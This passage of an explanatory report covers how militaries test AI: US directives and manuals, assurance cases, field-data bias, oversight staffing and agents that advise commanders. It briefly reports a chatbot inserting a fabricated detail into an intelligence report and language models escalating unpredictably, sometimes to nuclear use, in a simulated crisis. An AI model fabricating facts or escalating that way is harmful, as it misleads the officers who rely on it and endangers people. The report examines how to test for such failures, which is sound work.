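The rate of such errors is also unknown. One of CNN's sources said that similar fabrications had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, but nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports analysts produce, or how often analysts wrote false reports before they had chatbots. The case shows only that such an error can pass through several stages of a military alert.

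### Arguments over learning in early warning

Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk that he supports a ban on AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons but thinks it "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of the wider command system. He expects it to be hugely beneficial to early warning and detection. Matt McHugh of SciTec, quoted by SpaceWar, says more specifically that FORGE finds more threats sooner and lets crews "track them longer", but SciTec has given no figures.

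His claim is at least testable, because it concerns single launches, of which there are many recordings. Testers can run the old and new software on the same launches and look at those that only one of them detected. Suppose there are ten such launches and the new software detected all ten. If the two were equally good, that would happen in only about one in 1,000 comparisons. Testers can then run both on the same years of background data to see whether the new software also raises more false alarms. A good result would justify using the software to sort detections and point out faint missiles. Faster sorting also gives officers more of the available time to think.

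Officials at Rhombus Power say, according to The New Republic, that the company's software helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for nuclear preparations. The only account comes from the company, but if it is accurate, machine-learning software prevented a false alarm.

Paul Scharre, who has written about the risks of autonomous weapons, uses Petrov's case to argue against leaving the judgement to software. He argues that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do, without understanding the consequences. This is a strong argument against a system that decides alone, but a weaker one against software that sorts detections for an officer. The Soviet system already used such software in 1983, and a better classifier might have spared Petrov the decision.

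Retired Lt. Gen. John Shanahan ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and strongly favoured AI in the armed forces, but in 2019 he said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. In an article quoted by The New Republic, he calls the widespread use of AI to find and continuously monitor other countries' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing". His concern would remain even if the software made no errors. A government that believes an enemy can track all its missiles has a reason to launch them on a warning it would otherwise wait to confirm. Better detection by one country could therefore make a false alarm in the other more dangerous, and testing the software would not reveal that risk.

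## What military test rules require and how they are applied

In the United States, two documents bind the armed forces when they test learned components, and two guidebooks give advice. The main rule for weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which covers a weapon from design to use and applies even to guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire tests of systems with AI. Live-fire tests measure how much damage a weapon does and how well a vehicle or aircraft survives attack. The 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) both deal with developmental testing.

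### No required number

| Document | Binding? | Required reliability or confidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, January 2023 | Yes | None | Update ordered, apparently not announced |
| Manual 5000.101, December 2024 | Yes | None | Apparently in force |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems, 2025 | No | None that binds | Apparently current |
| Guidebook on autonomous systems, September 2025 | No | None that binds | Apparently current |

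The directive is the least settled of the four. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text is probably the latest public version.

Under that text, testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. The level of confidence should also match the consequences of an unintended attack or a loss of control. Neither the directive nor the manual sets a percentage, and each programme sets its own figure in its system requirements.

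The manual sets no single figure for all weapons, which would make little sense because a drone over open sea and one over a city need very different limits. But it also doesn't require programmes to state a confidence level with each success rate, a rule that would suit every weapon. It requires "robust statistical analysis" without specifying how much uncertainty is acceptable. A programme could therefore present five hits in five flights as meeting a 90 per cent requirement, although that result rules out only reliabilities below 63 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence.

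Trump's memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance even outside the intended conditions. Testers can measure both, but the memorandum doesn't set the level of performance required, so they still have to choose it.

### From the test plan to the front line

Suppose the army wants a drone that uses a learned recogniser to find enemy vehicles and attacks them without further approval. Under the directive, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the project before formal development begins.

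The programme then writes a test strategy. For a system with AI, the manual requires the strategy to include a model card, which describes what the model can and can't do, and a data card, which records where the data came from. Testers should also help write the contract, so that they get the developer's training data, the trained parameters and the training method. If the contract leaves these out, the testers may have to treat the recogniser as a black box.

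The manual divides the data into four sets. Developers fit the model to the first and tune it on the second. They share the third with the testers, so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, the independent test set, to themselves. It must include conditions unlike those in training, and it should grow over time. A fixed set would slowly lose its value, because developers who learn their score after every retraining can adjust the model to it without seeing the data.

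Engineers look for faults during developmental testing, and the September 2025 guidebook lists the usual obstacles. Requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test, and the behaviour of AI components in untested situations is unknown. Removing the operator also shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. The recommended methods include adversarial tests, runtime assurance and instruments that record what the software detected and which actions it selected. Engineers can use this record to tell whether a drone missed a vehicle because it failed to detect it or because it steered badly after detecting it.

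In the operational test, soldiers use the complete drone under realistic conditions. The testers have to decide beforehand what counts as enough testing. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and identifying which combinations of field conditions are missing from the tests. The second suggestion resembles the combinatorial coverage that Cody and colleagues studied. Testers also have to check whether soldiers can predict what the drone will do and notice when it behaves oddly. The live-fire tests must include attempts to deceive the model and to corrupt its training data.

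By law, the Pentagon can't move a major weapons programme beyond a small initial production run until operational testing is complete. Cheap drones may cost too little to count as a major programme, in which case the law doesn't apply in the same way.

Before the drone reaches the troops, senior officials review it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They must be satisfied that the tests established its reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including those for which a person chooses the targets, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. Exempt weapons aren't necessarily low-risk. The second exemption would probably cover Patriot, whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

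Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. In 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson told journalists that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Testing continues after fielding. The programme needs a plan for detecting when field data drift from the test data, and it must state in advance which changes will trigger new tests. The manual also mentions automatic alerts, a way to disengage the weapon, and a way to revert to an earlier version of the model.

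These rules apply mainly to supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. The Pentagon says openly that the manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI, the kinds of model whose behaviour is hardest to test, until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore covers the target recogniser in the army's drone, but not chatbots or agents trained like those in DARPA's dogfights.

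### Who may waive what

| Requirement | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|
| Senior review of an autonomous weapon | The deputy secretary of defense, for urgent military need |
| Legal review of a weapon | Nobody, under the directive |
| Manual 5000.101, for systems on the test office's oversight list | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| Test requirements for AI that are not in a statute | A board set up in January 2026 |
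| Operational test of a major programme before full production | Congress, by changing the law |

The newest entry, in the fourth row, comes from the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026. The strategy created a board to remove obstacles to fielding, and the board can waive requirements that don't come from a law. Manual 5000.101 is a departmental rule, so the board could apparently waive parts of it. It's unclear whose decision would stand if the test office refused an exception and the board granted one.

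The same strategy set a target of adopting new commercial AI models within 30 days of their release. The target is meant for general-purpose models, not the software in a missile's seeker. A month is long enough to run many automated tests, but too short for most tests that need a range, trained crews and several kinds of weather.

### An argument in place of a large sample

When a programme can't afford enough trials to support a claim directly, the September 2025 guidebook recommends, among other things, an assurance case, which is a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. Its writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check. At each division, they have to explain why the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the larger one.

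Suppose the army wants to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one launch in 1,000 ends in an attack on a protected object such as an ambulance. Showing this directly takes 2,995 launches without a wrongful attack. The writers of an assurance case could divide the claim in two:

wrongful attacks per launch = share of launches with a protected object in view × share of those in which the drone attacks it

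If the drone operates only in an evacuated area, 149 reconnaissance flights without a protected object in view show with 95 per cent confidence that the first share is below 2 per cent. Engineers can then fly an unarmed drone towards 59 different protected objects. If it never selects one, they can conclude with the same confidence that the second share is below 5 per cent. The product of the two bounds is one in 1,000, and establishing it takes 208 flights and no explosives. As with a component and its monitor, confidence that both bounds hold may be only 90 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent takes 255 flights in total.

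The saving depends on the argument that the two numbers will still apply in the war. For that, the area has to stay as empty as it was during the reconnaissance flights. If families return and a protected object is in view on one launch in five, the rate of wrongful attacks could be one in 100, ten times the limit. The recogniser would be no worse than before, so testing it further would not reveal the problem.

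An assurance case can also hide how little evidence there is. Writers usually draw the case as a tree of boxes, and a box that rests on three shots looks the same as one that rests on 300. The tree might also show an image test, a validated simulator and an engineer's judgement as three separate supports when all three are based on the same five seeker flights. Small doubts also add up. If the main claim depends on all of ten smaller claims, each with a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 50 per cent.

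The best-known failure of this kind involved the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence prepared its safety case, an assurance case about safety. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Many of those involved treated the case as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe after more than 30 years of flying.

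Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter and more honest ones. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have since proposed that writers list the reasons each claim might be false and answer them. This works best if somebody outside the programme writes the list, since the programme's own engineers have reason to want approval. A reviewer can also remove one piece of evidence at a time and check how much of the argument still holds. If the drone's safety case fails without the five seeker flights, it depends on those five results, however many boxes it contains.

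### The people who do the checking

The National Academies recommended in 2023 that the US Air Force put one senior leader in charge of testing AI, after finding only ad hoc procedures. The Pentagon has since published the manual and both guidebooks, which make the written guidance much better, but it has also reduced the staff who were supposed to apply that guidance.

DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, had 94 staff in early 2025. In May of that year Hegseth ordered a cut to 46 and an end to contractor support. He argued that the office had taken on redundant work that no law required, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. A single GMD intercept test can cost about that much, according to the American Physical Society. The cut reduces the number of people outside the armed services who can check whether a test plan was realistic and whether the results support the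 conclusion. It doesn't directly reduce the number of trials, because the services' own test agencies run most operational tests.

A second office, that of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, has similar problems. It oversees what the Pentagon calls responsible AI, which includes testing and monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports 378 AI uses across the department. The division that handles responsible AI had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. The council in which the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024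 until August 2025.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the main answers:

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
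| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding | 3 |

Finding risks is one purpose of testing, so the first answer is not bad news in itself. It would be more worrying if the other four teams had looked and found none. The second answer is weaker evidence of rule-breaking than it sounds. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal instruction, and that some of the projects were at an early stage.

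The third answer matters most for learned components, because nobody will notice that a recogniser has got worse in new conditions unless somebody measures its performance. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common this is. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three in 10 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent of all projects.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fill the staffing gap and give the council a charter. It had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

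### Counting hits in a war

Fielded weapons can supply far more results than a test range. Ukraine's forces launch huge numbers of drones against real vehicles, under real jamming, with ordinary crews. No range can offer this, and evaluators don't have to guess the operational profile. However, combat launches are not designed as experiments, which makes their results harder to use.

Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of Ukrainian attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An improvement that large is plausible because jamming usually cuts an ordinary drone's link in the last few hundred metres, where the software takes over. But these figures are field estimates, not results of a controlled comparison. Commanders may give the autonomous drones to their best crews or save them for targets the camera can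 see clearly, and either could account for some of the improvement.

The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. This common figure is even less useful here because it covers all drones, most of which people steer by hand, and because it is a share of casualties, not a hit rate. Weapons that usually miss can still cause most of the casualties if an army launches enough of them.

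Selective reporting can badly distort field data. Ukrainian drone units earn points for strikes that officials confirm on video, and they spend the points on new equipment. Crews therefore have a strong reason to upload their hits and very little reason to upload their misses. If a drone hits 40 per cent of the time, and crews report 90 per cent of their hits but a smaller share of their misses, the reported hit rate will be higher than 40 per cent.

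| Share of misses that crews report | Hit rate in the reports |
|---|---|
| 100% | 38% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 30% | 67% |
| 10% | 86% |

Collecting more reports doesn't help, because every report passes through the same filter. Analysts can put bounds on the true hit rate if they know how many drones the units launched. In the third row, 1,000 launches would produce reports of 360 hits and 180 misses, leaving 460 launches unaccounted for. The true hit rate must lie between 36 per cent, if all of those missed, and 82 per cent, if all of them hit. That is a very wide range for 1,000 launches, and the only way to narrow it is to find out what happened to the missing 460.

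The other difficulty is ground truth, meaning an independent record of what was there. An attack drone's camera stops working on impact, so a second drone has to film the result. Even then, the video may show a burning vehicle without showing whose it was. If investigators recognise only one wrongful attack in five, a true rate of 1 per cent will look like 0.2 per cent. Vehicles that the recogniser missed are even harder to count, because the software doesn't save pictures of vehicles it didn't detect.

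An army at war could still run a fair comparison with little extra effort by fitting the same drones with guidance modules, switching the modules on in a randomly chosen half of the launches, and filming every result from a second drone. If autonomy raised the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, about 30 launches would probably be enough to show it. Even a rise from 40 to 60 per cent would take only about 200. Crews might object to flying half their missions with the module off, but if the benefit is as large as in Bondar's figures, the experiment would take only a day or two.

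### Speed against independence

In a January 2026 speech quoted by KJZZ, Hegseth argued for fielding AI quickly, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". There are good reasons for this view. A weapon can't protect anyone while it is still in a test programme, and if the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a year-long test will measure performance against jamming the enemy no longer uses. Early trials also find faults that tests of single components miss.

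In May 2025, more than a dozen US Navy drone boats stopped responding during an exercise off California because of a software problem, according to the Wall Street Journal. In July, Reuters reported, one boat stalled during another test off the same coast, and a second boat ran into it and jumped over its deck. Neither fault involved target recognition, and testing single components would probably not have revealed them. The first was a common-cause failure, and the second shows that stopping can be a dangerous fallback when other boats are close behind.

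Both incidents happened during tests, and the main damage was to the boats and the companies' reputations. They are reasons to test such boats early and often, and not to send them into combat before testers have seen how they fail.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new Pentagon organisation designed for speed that would provide drones and robots to all the services. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should reach its first stage of readiness by 1 October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, its planners, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an October letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. The letter gave no date for the start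 of operational testing.

Choosing weapons by their test performance is much better than choosing them by presentation, but the winner's score in a competition tends to overstate its true performance, as does the score of the best agent in a simulator. If ten companies each enter a drone with a true hit rate of 60 per cent, and each drone gets ten shots, the best score will average about 83 per cent. The Pentagon can easily correct for this, provided someone insists on it, by giving the winner a new series of shots and ignoring the old ones.

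It isn't settled who that would be. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, West's office would handle technology development and developmental testing, and a joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would go further and create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Putting testers close to the troops makes tests faster and more realistic, but a command that exists to get drones into service quickly has an interest in favorable test results. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 because it didn't trust the services to judge their own weapons.

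Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked in a letter about the 90-day rewrite of Directive 3000.09 how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that an adversary might trigger an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. After such an accident, an allied government might close its bases or airspace to US forces, a consequence that a hit rate doesn't measure.

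The two positions conflict less if the army fields a weapon in stages. It could send 100 drones to one unit, in an area without civilians, with an observer from outside the programme recording every launch. If none of the 100 attacks a protected object, the rate of wrongful attacks is probably below 3 per cent, and the army can expand to 300 drones, then 1,000. The trial includes the enemy's latest tactics from the first day, and a serious fault affects 100 launches instead of 10,000. The plan fails if nobody records the launches properly, so cutting the staff who would do so seems a poor way to gain speed. Independent observers cost little compared with the weapons, and much of the delay in testing comes from a shortage of ranges and targets, which the cuts do not fix.

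### Britain, NATO and the lawyers

British rules rely more on written argument than on a fixed sequence of tests. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), makes named senior officers responsible for AI in each part of the armed forces. British military safety standards also call for a safety case, so the lessons of the Nimrod apply directly to a British weapon with a machine-learning component.

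The published principles focus more on people than on reliability. According to a comparison by The Cove, a professional-education site of the Australian Army, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The American directive similarly refers to appropriate levels of human judgement. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control" at the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

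None of these phrases specifies what to measure, but testers could define them in measurable terms. For example, they could plant wrong targets in an exercise and record how many the operators reject and how quickly. If operators reject 29 out of 29, their true rejection rate is at least 90 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If they fail such a test, their oversight is hard to call meaningful, regardless of their authority under the rules.

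NATO has no power to approve its members' weapons. Its revised 2024 AI strategy called for an alliance-wide network for testing AI, which could at least let members share test sites and methods. Sharing data would be more valuable, since each country has only a few images of any new enemy vehicle, but secrecy makes that harder.

Lawyers also review new weapons. Under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or buys a new weapon has to determine whether international law would forbid its use. The protocol binds Britain but not the United States, which has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. Among other things, the lawyers ask whether a weapon can be aimed at a specific military target or is indiscriminate by nature.

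Lawyers can often judge from the design whether a bomb or a rifle is lawful. For a drone with a learned recogniser, they also need to know how often it mistakes civilian objects for military ones, and in which conditions, so the legal review can be no more reliable than the test data. The law doesn't set an acceptable error rate. After retraining, a cautious government would repeat the review whenever the rate of wrongful attacks might have changed. The deputy secretary can waive the American senior review but not the legal one, so a lawyer with little test data could be the last person able to object.

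### Agents that advise commanders

The newest systems fall outside most of these rules. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents to support commanders in planning, battle management and targeting, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. These agents are typically language models that can carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as searching databases, comparing reports and drafting a plan. Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them. Officials said a human remains in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

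Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, so the Pentagon has no detailed binding procedure for testing generative AI agents in operational use. The main proposals for closing this gap are in Trump's June memorandum, which gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security. It also asked for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. GAO reports a more modest effort, in which officials compare AI uses with existing policy to find gaps and problems with safety or performance. None of these efforts has yet produced a published test for an agent that helps to run a battle.

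Early experiments suggest what such a test might measure. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of imaginary countries in a simulated crisis. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases some chose to use nuclear weapons. The models are now obsolete and the game was simple, so the results are weak evidence about today's agents. The method is still useful because testers can run the same crisis many times and see how much the decisions vary.

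Testers can't treat every run as independent, because runs of the same crisis resemble one another. If the correlation between those runs is 0.5, 50 crises run 100 times each give only about as much information as 99 independent runs, so testers need more crises rather than more runs of each.

Long tasks make the standard harder to meet. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete only 82 per cent of 20-step tasks without error. To reach 99 per cent for the whole task, it must get each step right 99.95 per cent of the time. Some errors cancel out or get caught, but others spread, as when a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo ended up in a finished intelligence report. Testers could therefore plant a false document at the start of a task and see whether the agent, or the officer reading its output, notices before the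 end.

The agent in use also has to be the one that was tested. Companies often update their models, sometimes without telling customers exactly what has changed. The memorandum requires that no company be able to materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. That would keep a test record valid for as long as the Pentagon keeps the same model. But under Hegseth's strategy, the Pentagon aims to adopt new models within 30 days of their release, and each replacement needs a new test record.
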